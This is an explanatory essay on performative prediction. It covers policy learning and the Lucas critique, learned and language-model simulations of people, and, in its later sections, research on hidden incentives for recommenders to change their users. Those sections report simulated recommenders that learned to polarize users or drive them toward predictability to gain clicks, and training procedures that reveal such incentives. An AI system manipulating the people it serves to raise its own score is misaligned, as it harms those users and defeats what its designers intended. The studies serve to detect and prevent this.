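The government fits this line correctly and chooses the lowest-cost point on it, 5% inflation and 5% unemployment. It aims for 5% inflation again and gets the unemployment it predicted, so the new data fall on the same line. It also believes that zero inflation would mean 10% unemployment, but if it held inflation at zero until people came to expect it, unemployment would be 5% and the government's cost would fall by half. Sargent, Williams and Zha explain in *Shocks and Government Beliefs* that the data don't reveal the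 mistake because the constant term, here 10, can stand in perfectly for the expectations that the government left out.

A system that keeps retraining on data it has influenced can reach a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) introduced the term for a situation in a game where each player makes the best choice given her beliefs, and those beliefs are right about everything that happens but may be wrong about what would follow moves that nobody makes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for a similar reason. But a stable point requires less than a self-confirming equilibrium. The model only has to fit the data it has influenced better than the alternatives the engineers allow, and it may still fit badly.

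Whether Sargent's government stays stuck depends on how it treats old data. If it weights all years equally, its estimates typically settle at the self-confirming equilibrium. If it suspects that the economy is changing and gives recent years more weight, a run of random shocks can shift its estimates enough for it to cut inflation. Expectations then fall too, and the new data show low inflation without high unemployment. In a simulation of 1,000 periods, inflation started near 5%, dropped almost to zero, stayed there for a long time, then crept back up before dropping again. Sargent and Söderström call it ironic that this procedure, which Lucas had criticized, produces better results than a government with the correct theory would achieve. A government that understood expectations but could not commit to low inflation would still be tempted to surprise people with higher inflation each year,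 and would end up at 5%.

Sargent, Williams and Zha estimated such a model for the United States. They concluded that shocks in the 1970s had led policymakers to misjudge the trade-off, and that by the early 1980s their beliefs had changed enough to account for the fall in inflation under Paul Volcker. *Why Inflation Rose and Fell* also explains the period by policymakers' changing beliefs and reports a good fit, but its self-confirming equilibrium has low inflation. In that model, inflation takes off when policymakers underestimate both the persistence of inflation and the natural rate of unemployment, the rate to which the economy tends to return. The two accounts differ on whether learning pulled the country out of a bad equilibrium or back into a good one, and a single rise and fall of inflation is little evidence for either over the other. QuantEcon's online lecture *The Lost Conquest*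 describes how Sargent and Williams applied this idea in 2025 to the Federal Reserve's slow response to inflation after the pandemic.

### Mistakes that come to light and mistakes that don't

Lucas worried about governments that adopt a bad policy because of a false belief. In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) argue that a false belief can last longer when it keeps a government from trying a good policy.

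They illustrate Lucas's case with a peasant and a dictator. The peasant can eat his seed corn, which is worth 1 to him, or plant it and harvest 4. The dictator takes 1 of the harvest in peacetime and all 4 in wartime, and war breaks out after half of all plantings. The peasant keeps 1.5 on average, so he plants. An econometrician sees that high taxes have raised 4 and low taxes only 1, and recommends high taxes every year. Once the peasant learns of the change, he eats his seed, and the dictator's revenue falls to zero, which is evidence that the recommendation was wrong.

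In their other example, an international agency advises two countries to grant monopolies to foreign investors. Each unit of investment is worth a combined 3 to the country and the investor with a monopoly, and 4 without one. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor moves everything to the other. In the agency's records, countries without monopolies therefore get no investment, so it keeps recommending monopolies. If both countries refused at once, the investor would have nowhere better to go and would still invest in both.

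The agency only has data on what happens when one country refuses alone. A platform can make the same mistake if it uses a small trial to predict the effect of a change to the whole platform. If it stops promoting gossip from a few creators, those creators may lose much of their audience because viewers can move to other gossip creators. The trial would not measure what viewers would do if the platform stopped promoting gossip altogether.

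The short-video platform whose bedtime campaign backfired may also have been making a self-confirming error about some users' interest in celebrity clips until the campaign accidentally exposed it.

Bargaining experiments suggest that people lose a lot by leaving some options untried. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Fudenberg and Levine calculate that proposers lost three to five times as much by not knowing which offers would be accepted as responders lost by knowingly turning money down. An impatient decision-maker may never experiment, so a self-confirming error can last forever. But a patient one experiments more, and for her the mistake Lucas described can cause the larger loss.

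### What a platform can learn from its logs

Tests on old data can reject a model that would do better in use. In the gossip example, suppose the platform is at the stable point of 2 and considers predicting 2.1. On its existing logs, 2.1 has an error of 0.61, slightly worse than the error for 2. If the platform uses 2.1 for everyone and waits for viewers to respond, the error falls to about 0.58. A live experiment can therefore correct a platform's mistaken belief, but the platform can also use it to find where steering viewers lowers its error.

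Could a platform predict the effect without the experiment? Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, studied what logs can reveal if they record each prediction along with the person's characteristics and the outcome. They trained a second model to predict the outcome from both. In the simplest case,

outcome = a × x + b × prediction

where x describes the person, a is its direct effect and b is the effect of the prediction. If the platform has always predicted exactly x, and the logs show outcomes of 1.5x, then a might be 1 and b 0.5, or a might be 1.5 and b zero. Both explanations fit perfectly. But if a new model predicts 2x, outcomes will be 2x on one explanation and still 1.5x on the other. More data of the same kind won't help, because no two people with the same x ever received different predictions.

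Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that the effect becomes identifiable in three situations:

- The predictions include some randomness, so similar people receive different ones. This works only for new models whose predictions fall within the range that the old model sometimes produced.
- The old model was more complicated than the direct effect of x. If the direct effect is a straight line but the predictions follow a curve, any matching curve in the outcomes must come from the predictions.
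- The predictions come in steps. If a platform promotes a clip only to viewers above some threshold, those just above and just below it are nearly alike, and a jump in their behaviour reveals the effect of the promotion.

Only randomization avoids assumptions about the form of the direct effect. It can be hard to justify in some fields. A bank, for example, would have to assign interest rates partly by chance. But platforms already run randomized experiments routinely.

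The researchers tested these results on census records to which they added simulated reactions to predictions. When the old predictions depended on people's characteristics in a fixed, simple way, the second model did worse with the predictions than without them, because it attributed effects of the characteristics to the predictions. A little random noise in the old predictions fixed this. Unlike on a real platform, one person's prediction in the simulation could not affect anybody else, and predictions could change outcomes but not the characteristics that the model used as inputs.

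A platform could also search for the performative optimum by trial and error, without modelling how people respond. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare the two approaches. Trial and error becomes extremely slow when there are many parameters to adjust. With ten parameters, the known guarantees require thousands of times as much data to halve the error. With a model of people's responses, four times as much data halves the part of the error that comes from chance. Any error from a wrong model remains, but even a somewhat wrong model can do better than trial and error when data are scarce. A platform that models its users can therefore steer them with much less data.

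### Changing people or learning about them

Most of the theory so far treats the platform as if it saw its whole population, but in practice a platform may test a model on some users and then release it to everyone. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) asks how much worse the model could do after release if people react to it. The paper proves a bound with one term that shrinks as the sample grows and another that grows with m/n, where n is the number of people in the sample and m is the most who change in response to the model in each round. The guarantee about how the model will perform on others therefore weakens as the model changes a larger share of the sample.

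In the worst case, the people in the sample make the predictions come true while everyone else does the opposite. For example, a navigation app might perform very well in tests in San Francisco, where drivers behave as it predicts, but fail when the company releases it across the Bay Area, where drivers avoid every road on which it predicts traffic.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the result with German records of people who lost their jobs in 2012. Job centres may use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and successful training then makes those predictions wrong. After two weeks, 1,816 of the 60,147 people (3%) had changed in at least one recorded characteristic. With 95% probability, a model retrained on the changed records would have an error on the original population at most 0.30 above its error on those records. Only 0.01 of that 0.30 came from the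 limited size of the sample, and the other 0.29 came from the people who had changed. The margin is wide, since a model that gave everybody a 50% chance would have an error of 0.69 on the same scale.

The margin is an upper limit, so the model might not do that badly in practice. Some of the 1,816 may also have changed for reasons unrelated to any prediction. The exercise is intended as an illustration, partly because historical predictions are rarely available.

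They recommend releasing the first version of the model, because each round of retraining on people who have already reacted weakens the model's guarantee. But the later rounds also show how many people react, and pooling them gives a better estimate of how strongly the wider population will respond.

After the first round, the gossip platform's records are likewise a poor guide to what viewers liked before the platform influenced them, but a good guide to how they respond to it. If an engineer plotted the mean and variance against the platform's predictions of 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75, each would follow a straight line. From the two lines, the engineer could calculate that the error would be lowest at a prediction of 2.4, which the platform has never made.

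## Can a large learned model of people replace a structural one?

The engineer who plotted the gossip platform's records could find a better prediction only because viewers' responses happened to lie on straight lines. When responses are less regular, economists derive their shape from assumptions about tastes, technology and constraints. Some now propose to let a large neural network find the shape in the data. In *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, Gupta and Imas argue that economists should get used to thinking of structure as something that "can be learned, rather than assumed".

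### A transformer in a simulated economy

Gupta and Imas tested the idea on a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. They simulated data from a New Keynesian model, a DSGE model like the three-equation example described earlier, using various parameter values. They trained the transformer on these data, then used it to forecast output, inflation and the interest rate over 50 periods in an economy with parameter values it had not seen. Its forecasts closely matched the true series, though they slightly understated the highest peaks and deepest drops. A linear regression on past values, of the sort Lucas criticized, had a mean squared error about ten times as large.

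The transformer did less well at tracing the effect of a single shock, such as a surprise decision by the central bank. It usually got the direction of the first effect and the rough size of the later effect right, but the path in between swung up and down too much and sometimes changed sign. A central bank that relied on such a path might reverse its policy at the wrong moment. Gupta and Imas concluded that the transformer had not fully learned the economy's structure.

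Even the good forecasts relied on information that a real economist does not observe. Gupta and Imas had given the transformer the economy's parameters and shocks, which together determine everything else in a DSGE model. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, a post on the blog whymacro, adds that the test parameters came from the same range as the training parameters. When Apoorva Lal reran the exercise with parameters further outside that range, both the forecasts and the shock paths got worse.

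The three-equation example shows why the range matters. In that example, a cost shock raises inflation by 1/(1 + 0.2φ), where φ is how strongly the central bank responds to inflation. Suppose a learner has seen only φ = 1.25 and φ = 3, where inflation rises by 0.8 and 0.625, and joins the two points with a straight line. For φ = 2 the line gives 0.725, close to the true 0.714. For φ = 10 it gives −0.075, so the learner predicts that a cost shock lowers inflation, when the true effect is a rise of 0.33. A transformer can fit a better curve than this, but nothing ensures that the curve is accurate outside the range of its data.

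Gupta and Imas responded with a second test, in which the transformer saw only the outcomes. Its errors were much smaller than those of a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a system's hidden state from observed data. This test is fairer, but the whymacro post points out that the filter had only one simulated history to learn from. The post also argues that neither test shows what happens after the rules of the game change. *Economists are becoming scaling-pilled*, an essay that supports learned structure, interprets the result as showing that some transformer can recover a New Keynesian model if given enough simulated data. Real economies don't produce that much data.

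The whymacro post takes its title from a paper by Chib and Tan (2025), who made up for the shortage of data by generating more. They fitted the Smets–Wouters DSGE model to real data, used it to generate millions of artificial histories, and trained a transformer on a mix of 90% artificial and 10% real data. The transformer then forecast seven American economic series up to 2025. According to the post, it learned from very few real examples that interest rates tend to stay near zero once they get there, but it was bad at predicting when they would rise again and forecast extreme deflation just before the largest surge of inflation since the 1980s. The artificial histories come from the same model whose estimated tastes kept shifting in Hurtado's exercise, so the transformer may have learned that model's mistakes.

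### Rules that move the economy somewhere new

Wenli Xu's *DSGE as a Structured World Model* tests how accurate learned models remain outside familiar conditions. Xu built DSGE-Gym, a set of simulated economies in which a network predicts the next period from the current one and the coming shocks. In a basic economy, networks trained under one policy rule had errors of 0.004 to 0.08 in ordinary conditions, measured against each variable's normal variation. When shocks were five times their usual size, the errors of the most flexible networks rose to between 3 and 4, up to about 40 times the ordinary level. A plain linear model's error under the same shocks was only 0.25.

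Xu then trained the same networks on the same number of data points that the DSGE model had generated under a wide range of shocks and policy rules. The table shows the transformer's error after a policy change.

| Change of policy | Trained under one rule | Trained under many rules |
|---|---|---|
| Higher and more persistent government spending | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| More generous unemployment benefits | 4.23 | 0.15 |
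| A carbon tax | 6.91 | 0.31 |
| Lower cost of starting a firm | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| A stricter central bank | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| A stricter bank, in the European Central Bank's 230-variable model | 0.16 | 0.25 |

In the first four rows, the new policy moves the economy to conditions that never occurred under the old one. Wider training cut the errors in these economies by a factor of roughly 10 to 280 across network types, and by more than 600 in one case. A stricter central bank keeps the economy closer to normal, in conditions that even a network trained under one rule has seen, so wider training helps little or even does harm. This agrees with Rudebusch's finding that a change in the Federal Reserve's rule barely shifted his reduced-form models.

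The rules in the test lay within the range that the wider training covered, so the large gains do not show that a network can predict the effects of an unfamiliar rule. Xu acknowledges this, and has yet to run the stricter test of leaving a band of rules out of training and predicting what happens under them. He also has not compared the DSGE data with wide-ranging data from a source without economic theory, so the benefit may come from the range alone. In these experiments the learned model does not replace the structural one, because it depends on the structural model for its training data and will repeat that model's errors about rules that nobody has tried.

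Xu also explains which quantities a network can still predict under a new rule. As described earlier, a model that has learned the effects of actions stays correct under a new rule if the rule matters only through the actions it selects. This condition holds for quantities determined by the past, such as a firm's stock of machines, which equals last year's stock minus wear plus investment under any government rule. It fails for forward-looking quantities such as prices, because people set them based on the actions they expect later.

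In Leeper and Zha's pricing equation, for example, the bank's new rule cut the effect of money growth on prices from 0.28 to 0.09. A network trained under the old rule would have kept predicting an effect of 0.28, even if it knew how much money the bank was now supplying. Xu concludes that the only remedy is to solve the structural model again under the new rule. That conclusion holds for a learner that has seen only one rule, but a platform that has tried many ranking rules could estimate how users' reactions vary with the rule, at least for rules that fall between those it has tried.

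Some researchers assume only people's goals and have a model learn their behaviour. *ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) simulates economies in which households use reinforcement learning to learn how to act under whatever tax rates they observe. When the simulated government changes a tax, the households change their behaviour without retraining. In one of these economies, a government that also used reinforcement learning to set its taxes achieved higher welfare than a government with no taxes. But the researchers specified the households' goal as the logarithm of consumption minus a cost of working, so the forecasts still depend on assumed tastes.

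### Language models as simulated people

Language models might avoid even that assumption, because they are trained on a great deal of text about how people reason and what they want. A researcher can describe a new policy in words to the model and ask what a person would do. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, suggest that people simulated this way are less susceptible to the Lucas critique, "if at all", because they can interpret a new policy and reason about its implications.

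Manning and Horton started from a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. Asking for 20 is the safe choice, but 19 is best against someone who asks for 20, 18 is best against 19, and so on. Among 108 students who had played, 62% asked for 17 or 18 and only 12% for 19. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, asked for 19 in 87% of its attempts.

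To bring the model closer to the students, Manning and Horton wrote ten descriptions of players, most of whom think a certain number of steps ahead, and chose the mixture that best matched the students' answers. They also built a mixture of agents with orders such as "always pick 17", which matched the answers perfectly. They then tested both mixtures against students' answers to two versions of the game with different payoffs. The fixed-number agents did worse than the untuned model, while the mixture of reasoning styles cut the untuned model's error by 84% and 71%. The fixed-number agents failed in the way Lucas said reduced-form models would, because they described what players did under the old payoffs but not why.

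In a preregistered experiment with 955 people and four new games, the reasoning mixture reduced the error by 53% to 73%. For a larger test, Manning and Horton defined a family of 883,320 games, drew 1,500 at random and collected choices from 4,249 people. Because of the random draw, the average result applies to the whole family. The table shows how many times more probability the mixture assigned to people's actual choices than each alternative did.

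| Alternative | Advantage of the reasoning mixture |
|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-4o | 1.54 times |
| Cognitive hierarchy model, in which players think different numbers of steps ahead | 1.48 times |
| Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is best given the other's | 1.38 times |
| Every number equally likely | 1.22 times |

The forecast in the last row treats every number as equally likely. On this measure, it predicted people's choices better than the untuned language model and both economic theories did. The mixture did modestly better than this forecast.

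These are good tests of prediction under new rules, but the players read the complete rules and then made a single decision. Neither people nor the language model need experience of the new rules to do that. A recommender's users, by contrast, never see its ranking rule and learn about it slowly from what appears in their feeds. Economists' theory of strategic reasoning also supplied most of the ten descriptions in the mixture. Agents built from historical figures or personality types did little better than the untuned model, even on the original game. The evidence therefore supports Manning and Horton's claim only for simple games with announced rules and a good theory of how people play.

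### Missing variety

Language models tend to give one typical answer where people give many, as GPT-4o did with 19. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, also found this problem in more recent models. They gave eight language models the age, income and other details of 1,000 survey respondents, and asked how American households would change their spending if their earnings rose or fell by 10%. Six of the eight matched the spread of real answers less well than a forecast that made all seven possible answers equally likely.

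They also reran a hiring experiment in which applicants chose between a standard office job and a more flexible one at various wages. As the wage gap changed, human applicants shifted gradually from one job to the other, while the language models switched abruptly. An employer who relied on such a model would conclude that a small raise attracts either no applicants or all of them. A platform could make the same mistake about a small change in its ranking, even if it had predicted the typical user correctly.

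Saxena and colleagues had more success with decision models, a new type of AI model that assigns a probability to each option on a list instead of writing an answer. The best of these matched the spread of human responses more closely than the language models did in the survey, the job choices and a set of economic games, although language models better predicted the most common response in the games. The decision models also reproduced the gradual shift in the hiring experiment. But all these comparisons used existing human data, some of it published years ago, so they are weaker evidence about new policies than Manning and Horton's new games.

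### Simulated users of AI assistants

Developers of AI assistants already use language models in place of people. The model plays a user who asks for help, answers questions and complains, while the developer scores the assistant or trains it on the conversation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026) tested this practice by having 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, using the same AI agent that served the simulated customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but it succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, in up to 77.8% of tasks.

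The simulated customers were too helpful. They volunteered order numbers and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Rewriting one simulator's instructions based on these findings made some of its habits more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The people were also acting, from a script about someone else's booking, so real customers with their own money at stake might differ even more from the simulated ones.

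Simulated users can also fail to do what the test requires. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that in nearly a quarter of the runs counted as successes, the simulated user had broken its instructions. An assistant trained on such runs may receive reward for a task that the simulated user did not carry out properly.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant by reinforcement learning and changed only the simulated user. One copy was trained with a language model instructed to act like a person. Its score in those conversations rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but when people compared it with the untrained assistant on writing tasks, they preferred it only 51% of the time, no better than chance. Another copy was trained with a simulator that the researchers had trained on real users'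 messages to chatbots. People preferred that copy to the untrained assistant 58% of the time. Using a larger model improved the simulator trained on real messages, but not the one instructed to act like a person.

The simulator's data came from people talking to two older OpenAI models. People may write differently to a different assistant, so the critique applies here too. Suh and colleagues partly checked for this with a second simulator, trained on conversations from another period with other assistants. The copy trained with the first realistic simulator still scored highest, at 82.8 against 76.8 for the runner-up. This is encouraging, but the second simulator is also only a model of users.

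### Predicting what changes

A simulator can match people's average behaviour and still miss how they respond to a change. Suppose real users object to 10% of an assistant's replies when it agrees with them and to 30% when it challenges them. If the assistant does each half the time, users object to 20% of its replies. A simulator that objects to 20% of replies whatever the assistant does will match this overall rate exactly. If the developer then builds an assistant that always challenges users, the simulator will still predict 20%, but real users will object to 30%.

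*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) found a similar error in practice. When the assistant challenged users' views, the rate of pushback changed far less in the paper's main GPT simulator than in real users. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer. Showing the main simulator real examples did not help, but limiting what it was supposed to know restored the effect of the challenge, apparently because it had been objecting to factual errors more than to disagreement. Many measures of realism would miss this error. For example, *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that a model trained to imitate users scored 94.0 on an index of resemblance to human conversations, against 80.6 for the best general-purpose model. The index does not measure how users' behaviour changes when they get a different assistant.

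To test that, a developer could train the simulator on conversations with several assistants, then use it to predict how users will behave with an assistant left out of the training data. The omitted assistant should differ from the others in some way that matters, or the simulator may only have to interpolate between cases it has seen. The prediction should also be more accurate than simple alternatives, such as assuming that users will behave as they did before.

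Passing the test once may not be enough if the developer then uses the simulator to train an assistant. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator must stay realistic as the assistant changes. Reinforcement learning can make an assistant very different from any that real users have encountered.

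## When does a learning system gain by changing its users?

A recommender can become more accurate by learning about its users or by making them easier to predict, as the gossip example showed. In that example, an engineer worked out the better prediction from the platform's records, but a training procedure might find it without anyone at the platform intending it.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning system gains by changing its users. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. The mix of users may change, as when inflammatory articles put off moderate readers, or the same users may start to click on different things. Such shifts can be welcome. A collision-warning device is meant to make drivers brake in time, and it changes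 its own data whenever they do. A news recommender that drives away its least predictable readers gets a better score, but the publisher wanted better predictions about the readers it already had.

### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if a behaviour would raise the learner's score. The incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

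When some of a platform's readers are easier to predict than others, there is an incentive to drive away the difficult ones. If training rewards the recommender only for its next prediction, it gets no credit for who comes back tomorrow, so the incentive stays hidden. A procedure that compares recommenders over whole months could reveal the incentive. Even then, the recommender might not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles drive people away.

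A recommender may still change people's tastes by accident when its incentive to do so is hidden, as ordinary retraining did in the gossip example. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive over giving the system an incentive to keep people's tastes fixed, since people also change their minds because of good arguments and evidence.

### Two tests of a learner

A recommender may leave its users unchanged only because it lacks the ability to change them. To rule this out, Krueger and colleagues designed two tests so simple that any learner should pursue the incentive once it is revealed.

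In the prediction test, the learner predicts two random numbers, A and B, in every round. Both average zero and the loss is squared error, so the best prediction for any single round is 0 for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for A, B will be exactly 0 in the next round. The table shows the average loss per round if both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1 (an illustrative value for B).

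| Prediction for A in every round | Error on A | Error on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Just above 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

The learner can do worse on A to make B easier. In performative prediction, 0 is called the stable point and a number just above 0.5 is called the performative optimum. A learner passes the test if it stays near 0.

Ordinary training passes because it uses gradient descent, which adjusts each prediction to lower the error on the current data. This method doesn't account for how today's prediction affects tomorrow's data, so the prediction for A settles at 0.

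Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which engineers use to find good training settings. It trains many learners side by side and, after a fixed number of rounds, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Suppose one learner happens to predict 0.6 for A. Its error on A is a little higher, but its error on B is zero, so it ranks near the top and the procedure copies it. With large populations, learners often failed the test, even though the loss they were supposed to minimize was the same as before.

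The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its past self. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did in the previous round.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more in either row, so a myopic learner should always defect, even though that earns it −0.5 a round and always cooperating would earn 0. Cooperation counts as failure because the designer has asked for a learner that considers only the current reward. On a platform, cooperating would mean showing posts that get fewer clicks today but change users in a way that brings more clicks later.

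Myopic learners almost always passed when they trained alone. They often failed under population-based training, and failed more with larger populations and more frequent copying. One reason is that the copying rewards results over a longer period than the learner's own training does. When Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying with a procedure that maximized total reward over several rounds, learners again failed by cooperating.

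But learners also failed when the copying took place after every round, which the longer period cannot explain. Krueger and colleagues suggest that they failed because a learner's current and previous choices are correlated. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it earns 0, while one that keeps defecting earns −0.5. The cooperator therefore looks better, even though either learner would earn more in the current round by defecting.

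The same correlation can mislead a single learner. Q-learning estimates the value of each action, here by averaging the rewards that followed it. Because the learner seldom switches, most of its experience of defecting comes from rounds after it had already defected. In 10 of 30 runs, a myopic Q-learner ended up cooperating most of the time. A reduced-form model makes the same kind of error when it credits an action with the effects of the circumstances in which people usually take it. However, the cooperation required a contrived start, in which the learner had a false record of a bad result from defecting and began as if it had just cooperated. Without that start, it always learned to defect.

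### A remedy that worked only in the tests

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each round. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so cooperating no longer improves its rank. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, and none of the Q-learners ended up mostly cooperating. It worked less well with only ten learners when the procedure copied them after every round; they still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

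It then failed in a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Seeing an article at the top made a reader more interested in that type of article. The stronger the reader's interest in the top article, the more likely that type of reader was to return. The researchers built these shifts into the simulation, so they tested only whether population-based training would make them larger.

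Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, the mix of readers and their interests changed faster, and the interests ended up further from where they had started. A recommender that learns faster might change its readers faster for that reason alone, so the researchers also compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, the shifts were smaller with population-based training than with ordinary training, and above 60% they were larger. The researchers concluded that only fairly good recommenders can exploit the incentive to change their readers. The pattern appeared only when the service started with a roughly even mix of readers and that mix changed faster than the readers' interests.

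Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shifts. The copies of the service began with identical readers, but those readers changed differently in each copy, so a recommender moved to another copy soon had readers unlike the ones it had learned about. A real platform that rotated its recommenders among groups of users would probably have the same problem.

A company can reveal a hidden incentive without using population-based training. If a team runs several versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the one with the most active users at the end, it selects for any effect on users that raises activity, including effects that no version was rewarded for in training. The result isn't necessarily bad, as Google found when it cut its adverts.

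### Finding the incentive in a diagram

An engineer may want to know whether an incentive is present before training anything. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, look for it in a causal influence diagram, which shows what a system decides, what it is trying to maximize, and the variables in between. Arrows run from causes to effects. For a recommender that maximizes clicks, the essential part of the diagram has two routes:

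posts shown → clicks

posts shown → user's later opinions → clicks

Designers want the recommender to gain clicks by finding posts that suit the user, but it can also gain them by changing her opinions.

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive with a thought experiment. A user is shown the posts that an optimal policy would choose, but she has the opinions she would have had after seeing different posts. If this change in her opinions changes the expected number of clicks, and does so for every optimal policy, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on her opinions.

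| Posts shown | Opinions she holds | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | Those she would have after calm posts | 5 |
| Angry | Those she would have after angry posts | 6 |
| Angry | Those she would have after calm posts | 4 |

The recommender's best policy is to show angry posts, which get 6 clicks. If the user saw the same posts but held the calmer opinions, she would click only 4 times, so the recommender has an incentive to influence her opinions. This incentive also determines the choice of posts in this example, because the recommender would do better with calm posts if posts had no effect on her opinions.

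A simpler test uses only the diagram. A variable can carry an instrumental control incentive only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to the goal. The user's later opinions lie on such a chain, but her original opinions do not, because the recommender cannot change what she thought before it acted. Everitt and colleagues proved that if there is no chain, no choice of numbers for the diagram can produce the incentive. If there is a chain, some choice of numbers will, although the numbers on a particular platform may not.

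Designers can remove the lower route by rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, so that the user's later opinions no longer affect the reward. The model has to predict what she would have clicked on before the posts changed her. If it also learns how earlier posts changed her, the route comes back. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw that post alone.

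The diagram cannot show how strong an incentive is, and its accuracy depends on the engineer's knowledge of what causes what. It also describes the best policy for a given goal, which a particular training method may not find, so a trained system may not learn to act on an incentive that appears in the diagram.

### A recommender that learned to polarize

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) extends the diagram to a series of recommendations and tests whether a learner would get more clicks by changing the user's opinions. Its simulated recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earns a point for each click. A "strong left" user begins with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Each right-wing post she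 sees makes her, on average, more likely to click on left-wing posts later, up to a limit of 75%. Right-wing users react in the same way to left-wing posts. The recommender observes users' clicks but not their opinions.

If the recommender shows the strong-left user 30 left-wing posts, the expected total is 12 clicks. Suppose it first shows her ten right-wing posts, and these are enough to raise her click rate on left-wing posts to the 75% limit. The ten right-wing posts get one click on average and the remaining 20 left-wing posts get 15, for a total of 16. Showing right-wing posts first increases total clicks as long as reaching the limit takes no more than 16 of them.

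The recommender, which used Q-learning and weighted future clicks almost as heavily as immediate ones, learned a strategy of this kind. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning their preferences, the second quarter showing mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and the rest showing mainly left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrist posts to centrists, whose tastes it could not change in the simulation. It also used the strategy on four users who were not part of its training.

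The recommender's strategy depends on the assumed backlash against opposing views, and under a different rule it would have learned something else. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this assumption on a 2018 study by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to such views on social media can increase polarization, but they acknowledge that their version is greatly simplified. The simulated users also never leave. Real users who saw a long run of posts they disliked might close the app, just as visitors to Yahoo's front page tended to stay away after seeing annoying adverts. The recommender would then lose the later clicks that made the strategy worthwhile.

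The gain may also be small. A much cruder recommender, which chose at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever source had done best, collected a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept arriving at the polarizing strategy even though a less harmful one would have done about as well. But the result also suggests that a platform in this situation could give up the strategy without losing many clicks. The comparison is imperfect, because the cruder recommender's random choices included some opposing posts, which polarized its users a little too.

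Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a basic form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy, so their result shows what an ideal learner would do in their small simulation. The neural-network versions that large platforms are more likely to use have no such guarantee and might miss the strategy of changing users. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes a follow-up simulation that deliberately rewarded some recommenders for manipulating users. This tests what a platform could do if it wanted to, and Sparr writes that it is not meant to prove that such manipulation is happening now.

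They also doubt that rewarding predicted clicks is a quick fix. If a user becomes interested in politics for her own reasons, a recommender that relies on a model of her old tastes will keep showing her too little of it. To keep the model up to date, the platform would have to distinguish changes the recommender caused from changes that would have happened anyway.

None of these studies measured the incentive in a deployed system, but Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of "user tampering" suggests how a platform might try. They say a recommender exploits user tampering if it would have learned a different policy in a world where its recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. A platform can't create that world, but it could train one recommender with credit for users' later clicks and another without it, then compare how much each one changes similar users. The definition is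 too broad to identify manipulation, because even a myopic recommender will learn a different policy if the people it learns from have changed.

### How far can a firm move people?

Researchers have measured how much influence a real service has over its users, whether or not it has an incentive to use it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, give the exact definition of the performative power mentioned earlier:

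P = the largest value, over all changes f the firm could make, of the average over users u of E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)]

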